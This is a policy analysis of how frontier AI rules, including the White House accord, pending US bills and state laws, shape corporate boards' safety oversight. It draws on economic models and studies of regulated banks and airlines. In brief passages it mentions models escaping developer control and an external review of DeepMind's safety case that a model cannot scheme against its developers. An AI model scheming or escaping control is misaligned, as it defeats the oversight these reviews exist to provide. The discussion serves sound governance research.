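1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
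2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they identify.

This gives directors a clearer job than any of the laws do. It also resembles the combination of internal and external auditors that Schuett recommends. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, which have not disclosed a dedicated committee, could need to create one or give their audit committees new work.

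However, the commitments are vague where a board would most need guidance. National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't specify what makes an auditor independent, what the auditor must test or whether anyone must publish the results. The accord also doesn't set out how the board committee should operate or what directors must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. A committee that read a bad report and asked managers to fix the problem after the launch might still claim to have kept the company's promise. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware is stricter because it lets the company's committee halt a release, but it applies only to OpenAI.

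The White House met the companies on 3 December and announced some dates, which CNA (2026) lists. The companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance with the accord.

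The commitment on boards is weaker than the one on auditors because a company whose committee hasn't met by February can say it tried, whereas a company with no auditor on 1 January has clearly missed a deadline. The committee's task at that first meeting is also narrow. It is to review whether the company has done what it promised the White House, which is different from reviewing whether its next model is safe to release, although the same directors could do both.

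The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is not legally binding, names no agency to supervise it and contains no penalties. But the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, may be able to punish companies for breaking their public promises. Cato, a libertarian think tank, likes this arrangement because companies can choose their own auditors without government licensing.

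The FTC might have a good case against a company that announced an audit and never had one. Its case over the board committee would be much weaker, since the companies promised only to aim for a meeting. The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case, and the administration generally prefers that AI companies police themselves.

For now, a developer breaks no law by ignoring the accord, though the signatories accepted that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress made the fourth layer compulsory, it could either let the companies design their own committees or specify details such as how many directors must be independent and how soon they must see an audit.

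### Bills and drafts that could block a release

Several proposals would go beyond audits and let the federal government stop a model from reaching the public. None is close to becoming law. Any federal bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The American AI Security Act is the most concrete proposal. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026, and it went to two House committees. MeriTalk reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before their first release and after substantial changes. Developers would also have to share information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

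The NSA would have 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. The company would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy without them if the government missed its deadline. For example, if a developer submitted a model on 1 March and the NSA extended its review, the developer would wait until 30 April at the latest. If the agency had not responded by then, the developer's executives and directors would have to decide without the government's view.

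This deadline protects companies from indefinite delay. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. But an overworked agency might let models through because it ran out of time. Directors would need to know whether the NSA had found nothing serious or had never finished its review. The review also seems to leave out some risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, so the board would have to consider those even after a favorable result.

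Anthropic has proposed a much narrower power in a draft bill shared privately with members of Congress. Its framework for the bill would cover developers of very large models whose AI business brings in over $500 million a year or whose AI research costs over $1 billion a year. They would have to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each company and its models, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

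An evaluator who found an imminent risk of the most serious kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend the model.

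This would get urgent information to the government even if executives wanted to hide it. Officials might then learn of a danger before the directors did, unless the evaluator or the company also told the board. Because the threshold is high and a judge is needed, the government would probably use the power rarely, leaving almost every release decision with the company. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, although protection against arbitrary government orders is also a legitimate concern.

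The Senate draft could be broader. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of mid-September, the senators had not published a text or settled who would test the models or how much power the government would have.

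*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the midterm elections, so in January the Republicans Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda and its Commerce Committee, respectively. The Democrats seem eager to investigate AI companies, but it is unclear which AI bill they will favor.

Lawmakers may return to the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and transparency reports, as the Washington Examiner reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Lori Trahan is reworking the bill and may advance it without her Republican co-author. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. This would address part of Christiano's worry about automated AI research.

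On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation on safety and security standards, ongoing oversight of developers and emergency response, according to Varona (2026). The recommendations place no duties on companies or directors until the legislature acts.

A federal law might also remove some existing checks. Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which could include Illinois's audits. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, while Trahan's new version would displace only those less strict. Directors therefore can't assume that today's state laws will still apply in 2028.

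### How the measures affect a board's decisions

Even a strong government power to block releases would replace the board's judgment only when the government forbids a release. If the government raises no objection, the directors can still delay or withhold the model, and they may have good reasons to do so if the officials examined only certain risks. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

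| Measure | Status | Work for the board | What can bypass the board | Could it replace the board's judgment on a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Receiving whistleblower reports each quarter; any task the company's framework gives it | Incident reports and risk summaries sent to the state | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; signing the code is voluntary | For signatories, a board committee or similar body oversees systemic risk | Incident reports and dealings with the AI Office | Partly; the Commission can seek a restriction or recall |
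| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Little that is specific to directors | Incident reports sent to the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Probably responding to audit findings | Incident reports sent to the state | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not yet binding on developers, as far as is known | None directly | Rules for auditors and certifiers | No |
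| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | None specified | Government testing arranged with managers | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A committee receives audit reports and ensures that the company fixes problems | Little | No |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in the House | Probably deciding how to respond to the NSA | NSA review arranged with managers | Yes, for the risks the NSA reviews, unless it misses its deadline |
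| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Unclear | Evaluators' urgent warnings to the Commerce Department | Yes, in extreme cases and with a judge's approval |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September; no published text | Probably overseeing how the company meets its duty of care | Unclear | Yes, subject to a court challenge |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced; under revision | Probably responding to audit findings | Unclear | Apparently not |
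| California's November recommendations | Recommendations only | Unclear | Unclear | Possibly, in an emergency |

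## Why might a board do less, or more, once a regulator is watching?

A law that leaves the release decision with the company can still change how carefully its directors make that decision, for better or worse.

### Why directors might do less

Suppose a board safety committee pays an outside laboratory to repeat every weapons test. If a government agency starts running a similar test, the laboratory is less likely to find anything new, so the directors may reasonably cancel it. This becomes dangerous if the agency also relies on the board, because each side would then be counting on a check that the other has cut back or dropped. The agency's officials might notice that the company has well-qualified directors and an outside laboratory, and spend most of their time on a rival that has neither.

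A law can also give directors a target that is too low. Suppose a committee has always insisted on six weeks of testing, and a new law requires four. Executives who want to launch sooner can argue that the state considers four weeks enough. Legislators may have chosen four weeks only because every developer could manage it, but a director who wants the other two weeks now has to justify them.

Audits carry a similar risk. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors deep access to developers' confidential information. They warn that without high standards, auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind changes in the industry.

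Compliance also takes up directors' time. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that pace, a committee that works 40 hours a year would have about 12 hours per release. If it spent five of them approving disclosures and reviewing an auditor's findings, it would have seven left to ask whether the next model is safe. This can happen even if the directors don't intend to rely on the regulator. It is also the easiest problem to fix, since the board can meet more often or hire staff to do the paperwork.

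Government approval might also make directors less curious. Directors know that people will judge their decision after an accident, and a favorable report from a government evaluator would help them defend it. Brundage and colleagues count this as a benefit of audits, which could document that a company took reasonable care and might support it in court. But a director who asks for another test after a clean result creates a written record of her doubts, when the file would otherwise contain only the clean result. Approval may not actually protect her in court, but her behavior depends on whether she and her lawyers expect it to.

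Finally, directors might feel less moral duty. Many people do more than the law demands because they feel they owe it to others. If a legislature sets a penalty for a careless release, directors may start to treat the release as an ordinary business decision and the penalty as one of its costs.

### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence for this last effect comes from parents who were late to collect their children. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents had not arrived. The contract mentioned no consequence for lateness.

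For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centers and kept the other four as a control group. Parents who came at least ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, or about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of about $380. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so the fine was small but not trivial. The centers dropped the fine at the start of week 17 without explanation.

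Late arrivals roughly doubled at the centers with the fine and stayed high after it ended. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per center per week, calculated from the researchers' figures for each center.

| Centers | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

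Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't rule out either. One is that the fine led parents to believe that nothing worse than a small payment would follow if they were late too often. Before the fine, they did not know what would happen, and some may have feared that the center would expel their child. After the fine ended, parents still expected nothing worse, so they had no reason to become punctual again.

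The other explanation is social norms. Parents may have seen a teacher's staying late as a favor they should not abuse. The fine turned the favor into a service with a price, and they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. This explanation needs a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to account for why lateness stayed high after the fine ended.

If the information explanation is right, the main danger is a weak penalty. Directors who had vaguely feared that the government would shut down their company after a reckless release might be reassured by California's limit of $1 million per violation. A much larger penalty would not reassure them, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. If the norm explanation is right, repealing a law might not restore the sense of duty it weakened. A state law that Congress later overrode could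 then leave boards less careful than if the state had never passed it.

However, the parents' behavior is a poor guide to how directors would behave. A parent decides alone whether to make a teacher stay late. Directors decide as a group, with lawyers present and someone taking minutes, and a mistake could kill people and end the directors' careers. The company would usually pay the fine, not the directors. The parents also knew that the center would notice every late arrival, whereas a regulator may never learn that a committee skimmed a report. Directors also already had legal duties and a commercial role, so a new penalty changes less about how they see their job.

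The effect is also less reliable than its fame suggests. In later survey experiments that described a similar day-care center, people said a fine would make them less likely to be late, and they returned to their earlier behavior once it ended. When a French city fined late parents, lateness did not rise as it had in Haifa. The city had explained the trouble lateness caused staff, scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and could still exclude a child.

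Some evidence suggests that fines can backfire on organizations too. *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation?*, a study from Norway, looked at owners of long-term care institutions whose patients stayed in hospital longer than necessary. When some of these care providers moved out of the area of a hospital that used fines, the problem shrank. A care provider is more like a company than a parent is, but deciding when to take back a patient is much more routine than deciding whether to release an AI model.

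Bowles and Polania-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed fifty experiments and found that incentives often weaken people's moral or public-spirited motives and less often strengthen them. In their account, an incentive can reveal something about the person who imposed it, suggest what behavior is appropriate, make people feel controlled, or affect how they form new preferences. They argue that well-designed fines can limit this damage and may even strengthen moral motives.

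Directors might feel less moral duty once a regulator is watching, but that is probably not the main reason to worry about boards. They could care about the public as much as before and still do less, because they rely on the regulator or run out of time.

### Why directors might do more

The clearest benefit of a regulator is better information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards get full, unredacted audit reports even when the public sees only a summary. They also cite pre-release tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed.

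Outside reviewers can also find weaknesses in an argument that looks convincing to the people who wrote it. Google DeepMind claimed in a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough, that a model was unable to scheme, or secretly work against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found gaps in it that are important given how much depends on a decision to deploy a model. The reviewers blamed the current state of the field more than the company. A director with no background in the subject would have struggled to find those gaps alone.

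The reviewers also worry that publishing criticism could discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. This is mainly a problem for voluntary review, because a legal duty to share would remove the developer's choice. Managers could still respond to such a duty by writing down less.

Directors may also fear being found out. If nobody else examines a weapons test, a committee that barely reads the results might never be caught, because most models will not cause a disaster. A regulator makes it more likely that someone will show the directors missed a problem they could have found. Brundage and colleagues expect that companies may invest in better safeguards earlier if they anticipate an independent review. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes the stronger claim that without regular independent checks, a company's risk management can quickly deteriorate and become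 "purely performative".

Directors' fear of being embarrassed by a regulator's finding depends partly on who hears about it. If an agency privately tells the head of testing that her team missed something, the directors have little to fear. They have much more reason to prepare if the agency publishes its findings or sends them to the whole board. These are plausible expectations, not measurements of what boards at AI developers did.

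Some rules might make a board do more by requiring a committee where the company has none, since there is no existing committee work to cut back. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored well on board oversight. A law that required a board safety committee would therefore force most of the other ten companies to change at least their documents, and some would have to appoint directors to a new role. The new committee might do little, but its members would meet regularly and have a reason to ask for test results.

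Regulation can protect a careful board from losing sales to less careful rivals. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and each would lose $200 million in sales if it alone delayed for more testing. If both delayed, each might lose only $20 million. A board might accept the smaller loss but not the larger one, so a rule that made both companies wait could let its directors do the extra testing they already thought was right.

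This kind of pressure could affect audits as well as launches. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking that people at a developer still understand research that AI systems have largely automated. It warns that developers may gradually weaken these audits to stay ahead in the race, although their leaders also have an interest in keeping that understanding. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that if only some companies take part in voluntary audits, the responsible ones bear the costs while the public remains exposed to the riskiest companies.

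However, a rule protects a developer from losing ground to rivals only for precautions required of everyone. If the rule requires four weeks of testing and the board wants six, the developer still bears the competitive disadvantage of the extra two weeks.

### A worked example

Some of these effects are easier to compare with numbers, so the example below uses hypothetical ones.

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw. The board catches it before release with probability *e*, which the directors can raise by working harder. A regulator independently catches it with probability *r*. The chance that both miss it is (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*).

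The board's effort costs *c*·*e*²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. A flaw that both miss costs the company *L*. The directors choose *e* to make the total expected cost as small as possible:

*c*·*e*²/2 + *L*(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

At effort level *e*, slightly more effort costs the board *c*·*e* per unit and saves *L*(1 − *r*) per unit in expected losses. The board's best choice is where the two are equal, at *e* = (*L*/*c*)(1 − *r*), so it does less when the regulator is better (higher *r*).

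Suppose *L*/*c* is 0.8. Without a regulator, the board catches 80% of flaws. If a regulator catches half of all flaws, the board cuts its own rate to 40%. The board then misses 60% of the 50% that the regulator misses, so 30% of flaws get past both, up from 20% with the board alone.

| Regulator catches | Board catches | Both miss | Both miss if the company pays *L* for flaws that only the regulator catches |
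|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 60% | 30% | 15% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 10% |
| 75% | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 90% | 8% | 9.2% | 2% |

A regulator has to catch more than 75% of flaws to be better than no regulator. That is hard for an agency that has just hired its first testers.

Doing less can make financial sense for the company. If *L* is $80 million and *c* is $100 million, its expected cost falls from $48 million without a regulator to $32 million with one that catches half of all flaws. The company saves more on effort than it loses from the extra flaws that get through. The public gets none of those savings and faces more danger.

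In the last column of the table, the company also pays *L* whenever the regulator catches a flaw that the board missed. A flaw the board misses then costs the company the same amount whether or not the regulator catches it, so the directors keep *e* at 0.8. With a regulator that catches half of all flaws, the share that both miss falls to 10%.

A smaller charge can also help. At *r* = 0.5, the charge would have to be half of *L*, or $40 million, to bring the missed share back down to 20%. A charge of $1 million, California's maximum for one violation, would lower the share only from 30% to about 29.75%.

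The result depends heavily on the board being good to begin with. With this cost of effort, a weak regulator backfires only if the board alone would have caught more than half of all flaws. If *L*/*c* is 0.4, the board alone misses 60% of flaws, and adding a regulator that catches half reduces this to 40%. A mediocre regulator therefore helps most at companies with careless boards and does the most harm at the few with excellent ones.

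The example also assumes that the board learns nothing from the regulator. If the regulator's findings reduced the burden of the directors' work by a third, the missed share at *r* = 0.5 would return to 20%. If they halved that burden, the directors would keep *e* at 0.8 even without a charge.

Two other assumptions are probably too favorable to regulation. The first is that directors know exactly how good the regulator is. Real directors might trust it too much. If they believed it caught 90% of flaws when it caught 50%, the board and the regulator together would miss 46%. The second is that the regulator's catches are independent of the board's. An agency that reads the same summaries as the board and repeats the same tests will tend to miss the same flaws, so it adds less protection than its own success rate suggests.

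Finally, *L* is the company's loss, which may be far smaller than the harm to the public. A company can't lose more than it owns, even if its model helps cause a pandemic. The directors in the example also have no conscience, and directors with one would probably cut back less.

### Two models of AI safety rules

Economists and computer scientists have built more detailed models of how safety rules affect AI companies. In the two models below, each company is a single decision-maker that chooses how much to invest in safety. Neither model includes a board, so they can only suggest how directors might respond.

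*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share revenue. Next, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much more to add. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything. Customers pay more for a safer product, but each company's costs rise with the square of its own investment.

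In the simplest example, safety reaches 0.5 without any regulation. If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49. This seems odd because the companies were already exceeding the requirement.

This happens because the rule makes the specialist responsible for any shortfall. Suppose the companies split revenue evenly. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25. The specialist would add 0.25 whatever the generalist did, so if the generalist contributed less, the final product would be less safe and earn less. With the rule, the generalist can contribute nothing, because the specialist must reach 0.49 alone and still makes a tiny profit. The generalist saves its entire investment and loses only a little revenue.

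Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies in this simple game get part of the revenue, some weak rule on the specialist backfires. The harmful rules are set just below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway, and their range is wider when the generalist gets a larger share. The researchers also simulated almost 50,000 games in which companies invest in both performance and safety, and found the same pattern.

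Rules on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the generalist has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist has to bring the product up to 1, safety doubles and, with an even split, each company's profit rises by a third. Both would have liked to invest this much, but neither could trust the other to do so without a law. Careful boards face a similar problem with their rivals, as discussed earlier, but these companies are partners.

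The backfiring result is less worrying for current frontier AI laws than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns rules that fall only on the specialist. California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the generalist, the company that builds the AI model. In one example with three specialists, a rule on the generalist alone slightly improved safety in all three uses.

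*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) does not find the backfiring effect. The paper models one AI provider and at least two competing firms that use the provider's AI, such as travel agencies using a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancellations. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety. Each firm then negotiates its fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to produce. The firms bear the costs of accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer model.

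In this model, a firm wants a certain total amount of safety work and does whatever the provider doesn't. Suppose it wants ten useful units. If the provider supplies four, the firm adds six. If a regulator makes the provider supply seven, the firm adds three, and the total is still ten. The total rises only if the provider has to supply more than ten. The rule therefore replaces some of the firm's own work but never makes the product less safe.

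A minimum standard for the firms works in a similar way. It increases total investment only if it is higher than the level they would have met anyway. But very strict rules reduce profits and may drive the provider out of the market or lead firms not to use AI. Tsoy also finds that competition usually makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because it does not get the full benefit of its work.

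Tsoy says the two models reach different results because the one by Laufer and colleagues has simpler costs and leaves out direct competition and detailed bargaining. The difference also reflects how the second company responds when the first cuts back. In Tsoy's model, the firms make up the shortfall for their own reasons, so a weak rule on them adds nothing for the provider to exploit, whereas in the other model the specialist makes it up only because the law forces it to.

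Boards may also differ in how they respond to a regulator's work. Some might look harder at a weapons test after learning that the government had examined it only briefly, as Tsoy's firms would, while others might spend the same two hours on it whatever anyone else had done. Boards that make up for a brief government review are much easier to regulate safely.

But Tsoy's result gives limited reassurance about the most severe risks, because the model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophes. It focuses on smaller errors whose costs fall on the firms. A travel agency has good reason to fix a chatbot that annoys its customers, but a developer may have a weaker financial reason to prevent a biological attack that is unlikely in any one year and would mostly harm people who never bought its product.

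## What happened to boards in other regulated industries?

Economists have spent decades studying the boards of banks, airlines and utilities, which had regulators long before AI developers did. The main difficulty is telling whether regulation caused the differences they found. If banks have more independent directors than software companies, regulators may be the reason, or bank owners may want such directors anyway. Researchers have tried several methods of separating these explanations, which is partly why their results differ.

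### Comparing regulated and unregulated companies

The simplest way to study how regulation affects boards is to compare regulated and unregulated companies at the same time. Booth, Cornett and Tehranian did this in *Boards of directors, ownership, and regulation* (2002) to test whether regulation substitutes for a company's internal monitoring. Economists expect companies to trade one internal check for another. For example, a company whose managers own a lot of its stock may need fewer outside directors, because those managers already lose money when the company does badly. Booth and colleagues found that these trade-offs were weaker at banks and utilities than at industrial companies. This fits the idea that a regulator was already doing part of the monitoring, so the exact mix of internal checks mattered less.

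Becher and Frye (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does regulation substitute or complement governance?*, which studied companies that were selling shares to the public for the first time. Regulated companies had bigger boards than unregulated ones, and a larger share of their directors were there to monitor managers. If regulation replaced internal monitoring, regulated companies should have saved money by appointing fewer of these directors. Both groups gave executives about the same amount of stock-based pay. Becher and Frye suggest that companies face pressure from regulators to monitor their managers well, which would make the two forms of oversight complements.

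These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Pressure from a regulator could produce both. If a regulator expects every bank to have at least eight outside directors on a board of ten, banks will have more outside directors than industrial companies, as Becher and Frye found. The number will also hardly vary with how much stock the managers own, as Booth and colleagues found. Neither result measures how well the outside directors do their job.

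This evidence isn't conclusive, because Becher and Frye found that the trade-offs with insiders' stock ownership looked much the same at regulated and unregulated companies. But the companies they studied were new to the stock market and had probably just chosen boards that would appeal to investors, whereas large banks and utilities have had decades to adapt to their regulators.

Both studies share a more serious weakness. Regulated industries also differ from others in how much competition they face, how easily outsiders can judge their business, and many other ways, so a comparison between banks and manufacturers can't easily isolate the effect of a bank regulator. According to *Industry, Investment Opportunities, and Corporate Governance Structures*, factors of this kind can explain up to half of the variation in how companies are governed.

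### What changed after deregulation

Studying the same companies before and after deregulation avoids some of this problem. Kole and Lehn did this in *Deregulation and the adaptation of governance structure* (1999), which covers American airlines from 1971 to 1992. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 began to end federal control of fares and routes.

After deregulation, fewer owners held more of the airlines' stock. Chief executives received higher pay and more stock options, and boards became smaller. The airlines slowly came to resemble companies that had never been regulated. Kole and Lehn take the slow pace as a sign that such changes are costly.

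Owners with large stakes have more reason to watch managers, so they may have taken over some of the regulator's work. The effect on the directors' own monitoring is less clear. A smaller board has fewer people to ask questions, but it may find it easier to argue and reach a decision.

Becher and Frye also studied deregulation and found that regulated companies appeared to reduce monitoring afterward. This counts against the theory that regulators make boards relax, because directors who had been relying on a regulator should have done more once it was gone. The finding fits better with the explanation that some directors had been on the board because the regulator wanted them there.

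However, deregulation usually lets in competitors as well as changing oversight. An airline that suddenly faces lower-priced rivals may pay its chief executive more because the job has become harder. *Does Deregulation Affect the Structure of Corporate Governance?* (2021) finds that American trucking companies changed their internal governance and takeover defenses after a 1994 reform, but competition increased at the same time. *Product Market Competition and Corporate Governance Structure Change* adds that different segments of an industry responded differently to deregulation and the competition it brought, which an industry-wide average can hide.

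Airlines are also an imperfect guide to safety oversight, because the 1978 law removed controls on prices and routes but left federal safety rules for aircraft in place. The airlines' directors lost a regulator that limited what the company could charge, which is different from losing one that checks whether its product is dangerous.

### When the Federal Reserve watched some banks less closely

The cleanest test comes from small American banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, which own banks. It monitors the smaller ones mostly remotely, by checking their financial statements and comparing them with those of similar companies. In March 2006, it raised the asset threshold for filing the most detailed statements from $150 million to $500 million. About 1,300 companies switched to a much shorter form, and the two groups the Fed used to compare small companies shrank from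 1,425 members to 172.

Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, followed 208 listed companies from 2004 to 2007. Of these, 108 had assets between $150 million and $500 million and became less closely supervised. The other 100 had assets between $500 million and $850 million, so their supervision changed little. He measured internal monitoring by each company's spending on outside professionals such as consultants and auditors.

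The method compares the change in average fees at the less-supervised companies with the change at the others. If fees rise from $100,000 to $130,000 in the first group and from $100,000 to $104,000 in the second, the first group's fees end up 25% higher than the second's. Only that gap counts as the effect of weaker supervision, because anything that raised fees throughout banking would have raised them in both groups.

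The actual effect was also 25%. It came to about $27,000 a quarter for the average less-supervised company, or 3.8% of its earlier quarterly profit. In their annual reports, the companies linked the spending mainly to internal controls, and consultants' fees rose much more than auditors' fees. The increase was larger where the chair owned a lot of stock and was not also the chief executive, which suggests that people with money at stake and some distance from management pushed for the spending.

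When the supervisor looked less closely, companies paid for more checks of their own, which is crowding out in reverse. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Fed decided which companies qualified based on their assets in June 2005, five months before it announced the plan, so companies couldn't shrink to qualify. Investors had also valued the companies that qualified and those that didn't similarly until the change.

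The companies did not fully replace the oversight they had lost. The market value of their equity fell by about 7% relative to its book value, compared with the other companies, or around $4 million for an average company. The extra fees explain about a quarter of that fall. Bisetti attributes the rest to managers who took advantage of weaker oversight. He infers this by ruling out other explanations and accepts that it is hard to prove.

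One of those explanations, that investors had less information, does not seem to account for the loss in value. The public can read much of what companies file with the Fed, but the 29 companies that chose to keep filing the long form lost about as much value as those that stopped. There is also some direct evidence about managers. During the financial crisis that began in 2007, the less-supervised companies cut the money they set aside for bad loans by more than their performance justified, which made their profits look better than they were.

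If the effect works the same way in both directions, a company that gains a supervisor will spend somewhat less on its own checks but be better monitored overall. This crowding out would be milder than in the earlier worked example, where a board's cutbacks could leave more flaws undetected than if there were no regulator. But the effect might differ by direction, because a company that loses its supervisor has to build new checks, while directors who are used to asking questions might keep asking them after a regulator arrives.

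The study's main weakness for this purpose is that professional fees only indirectly measure what directors do. A board can approve a consultant's contract in a few minutes and never read the report. The companies were also small, and the supervision they lost was mostly analysis of financial statements. *The Value of Regulators as Monitors* (Bisetti, 2024), the version published five years later, still finds substitution and describes the banks as making up for weaker surveillance with "costly internal audits".

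After the financial crisis, the US government abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks known as thrifts, and moved them under stricter supervisors. In *The death of a regulator*, Granja and Leuz find that the thrifts then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% on average. The increase was concentrated in thrifts with plenty of capital, especially those that had changed how they were managed. An earlier summary of the research (Granja and Leuz, 2019) also linked the increase to thrifts where many directors had been replaced.

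Here, supervision and internal governance look more like complements than substitutes, because stricter supervision seems to have led some banks to run themselves better. The evidence about boards is weaker, since the outcome measured is lending and nobody assigned new directors to thrifts at random. Supervisors may have pushed out poor directors, or banks that already planned to improve may have replaced their directors anyway.

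The two results might differ because the supervisors were doing different jobs. The Fed's analysis of a company's accounts can replace similar work by a consultant, but a company can't hire anyone with a supervisor's power to insist that managers fix a problem. A government test of an AI model is closer to the Fed's analysis, because a developer can pay an outside laboratory to run a similar test. A legal order to add safeguards before a release is less likely to lead directors to cut anything back, because a board can't buy a substitute for it.

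### Whether independent directors improved decisions

Most of these studies measure whether companies have monitors, not whether the monitors do any good. *Board Monitoring, Regulation, and Performance in the Banking Industry* (Hagendorff, Collins and Keasey, 2010) examines bank acquisitions, which the buyer's board clearly has to review. It measures how the buyer's stock price moved around the announcement, in the United States and twelve European economies. Buying another bank often makes executives more powerful and better paid while losing money for shareholders, so a good board should block the worst deals.

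Banks with more independent and more diverse boards made better acquisitions, but only in countries with strict bank regulation. Where regulation was looser, the makeup of the board was "virtually irrelevant". Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that directors and regulators complement each other, and that attempts to improve bank boards work best alongside strict regulation.

Strict bank regulation may make independent directors more effective because executives are more likely to listen to a director's objection when they know a regulator might object too. If this also happened at AI developers, a safety committee would be more effective where the government could act on a bad test result. But countries with strict bank regulation may also have better courts, better-informed investors or more experienced directors, any of which could help independent directors do their job.

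In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance and Regulation*, Bruno and Claessens summarize their broader study of about 2,350 companies in 23 countries. They found instead that independent boards and independent board committees improved company performance whatever the legal system. However, well-governed companies were worth less in countries with strict laws than in those with more flexible ones, and stricter laws didn't necessarily help badly governed companies. Bruno and Claessens think too much monitoring can discourage managers from taking the initiative.

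Bruno and Claessens compared laws that protect investors at companies in general, while the merger study compared regulators that oversee one industry. A shareholder's right to sue is a much more distant threat to a bank's executives than an official who can punish the bank, so the merger study is somewhat closer to the position of an AI developer under a specialist regulator. Neither result is firm enough to rely on alone, and De Haan and Vlahu's survey of research on bank governance found no conclusive link between particular governance arrangements and bank performance.

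Using stock prices to measure good oversight has another problem. If a safety committee delayed a dangerous model for three months, the developer's stock price might fall, and by the measure used in both of these studies, the decision would count as a failure.

### Rules that changed the board itself

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US stock exchanges required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Many already did, so researchers could compare them with the companies that had to change their boards.

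Guo, Lach and Mobbs (2015), in *Tradeoffs between Internal and External Governance*, found that companies forced to add independent directors reduced other pressures on their managers. They made takeovers harder, gave their officers and directors more legal protection, and borrowed less, which left them less exposed to lenders' scrutiny. Companies that had been more exposed to a given pressure reduced it more. Guo and colleagues conclude that companies treat internal and external checks as substitutes.

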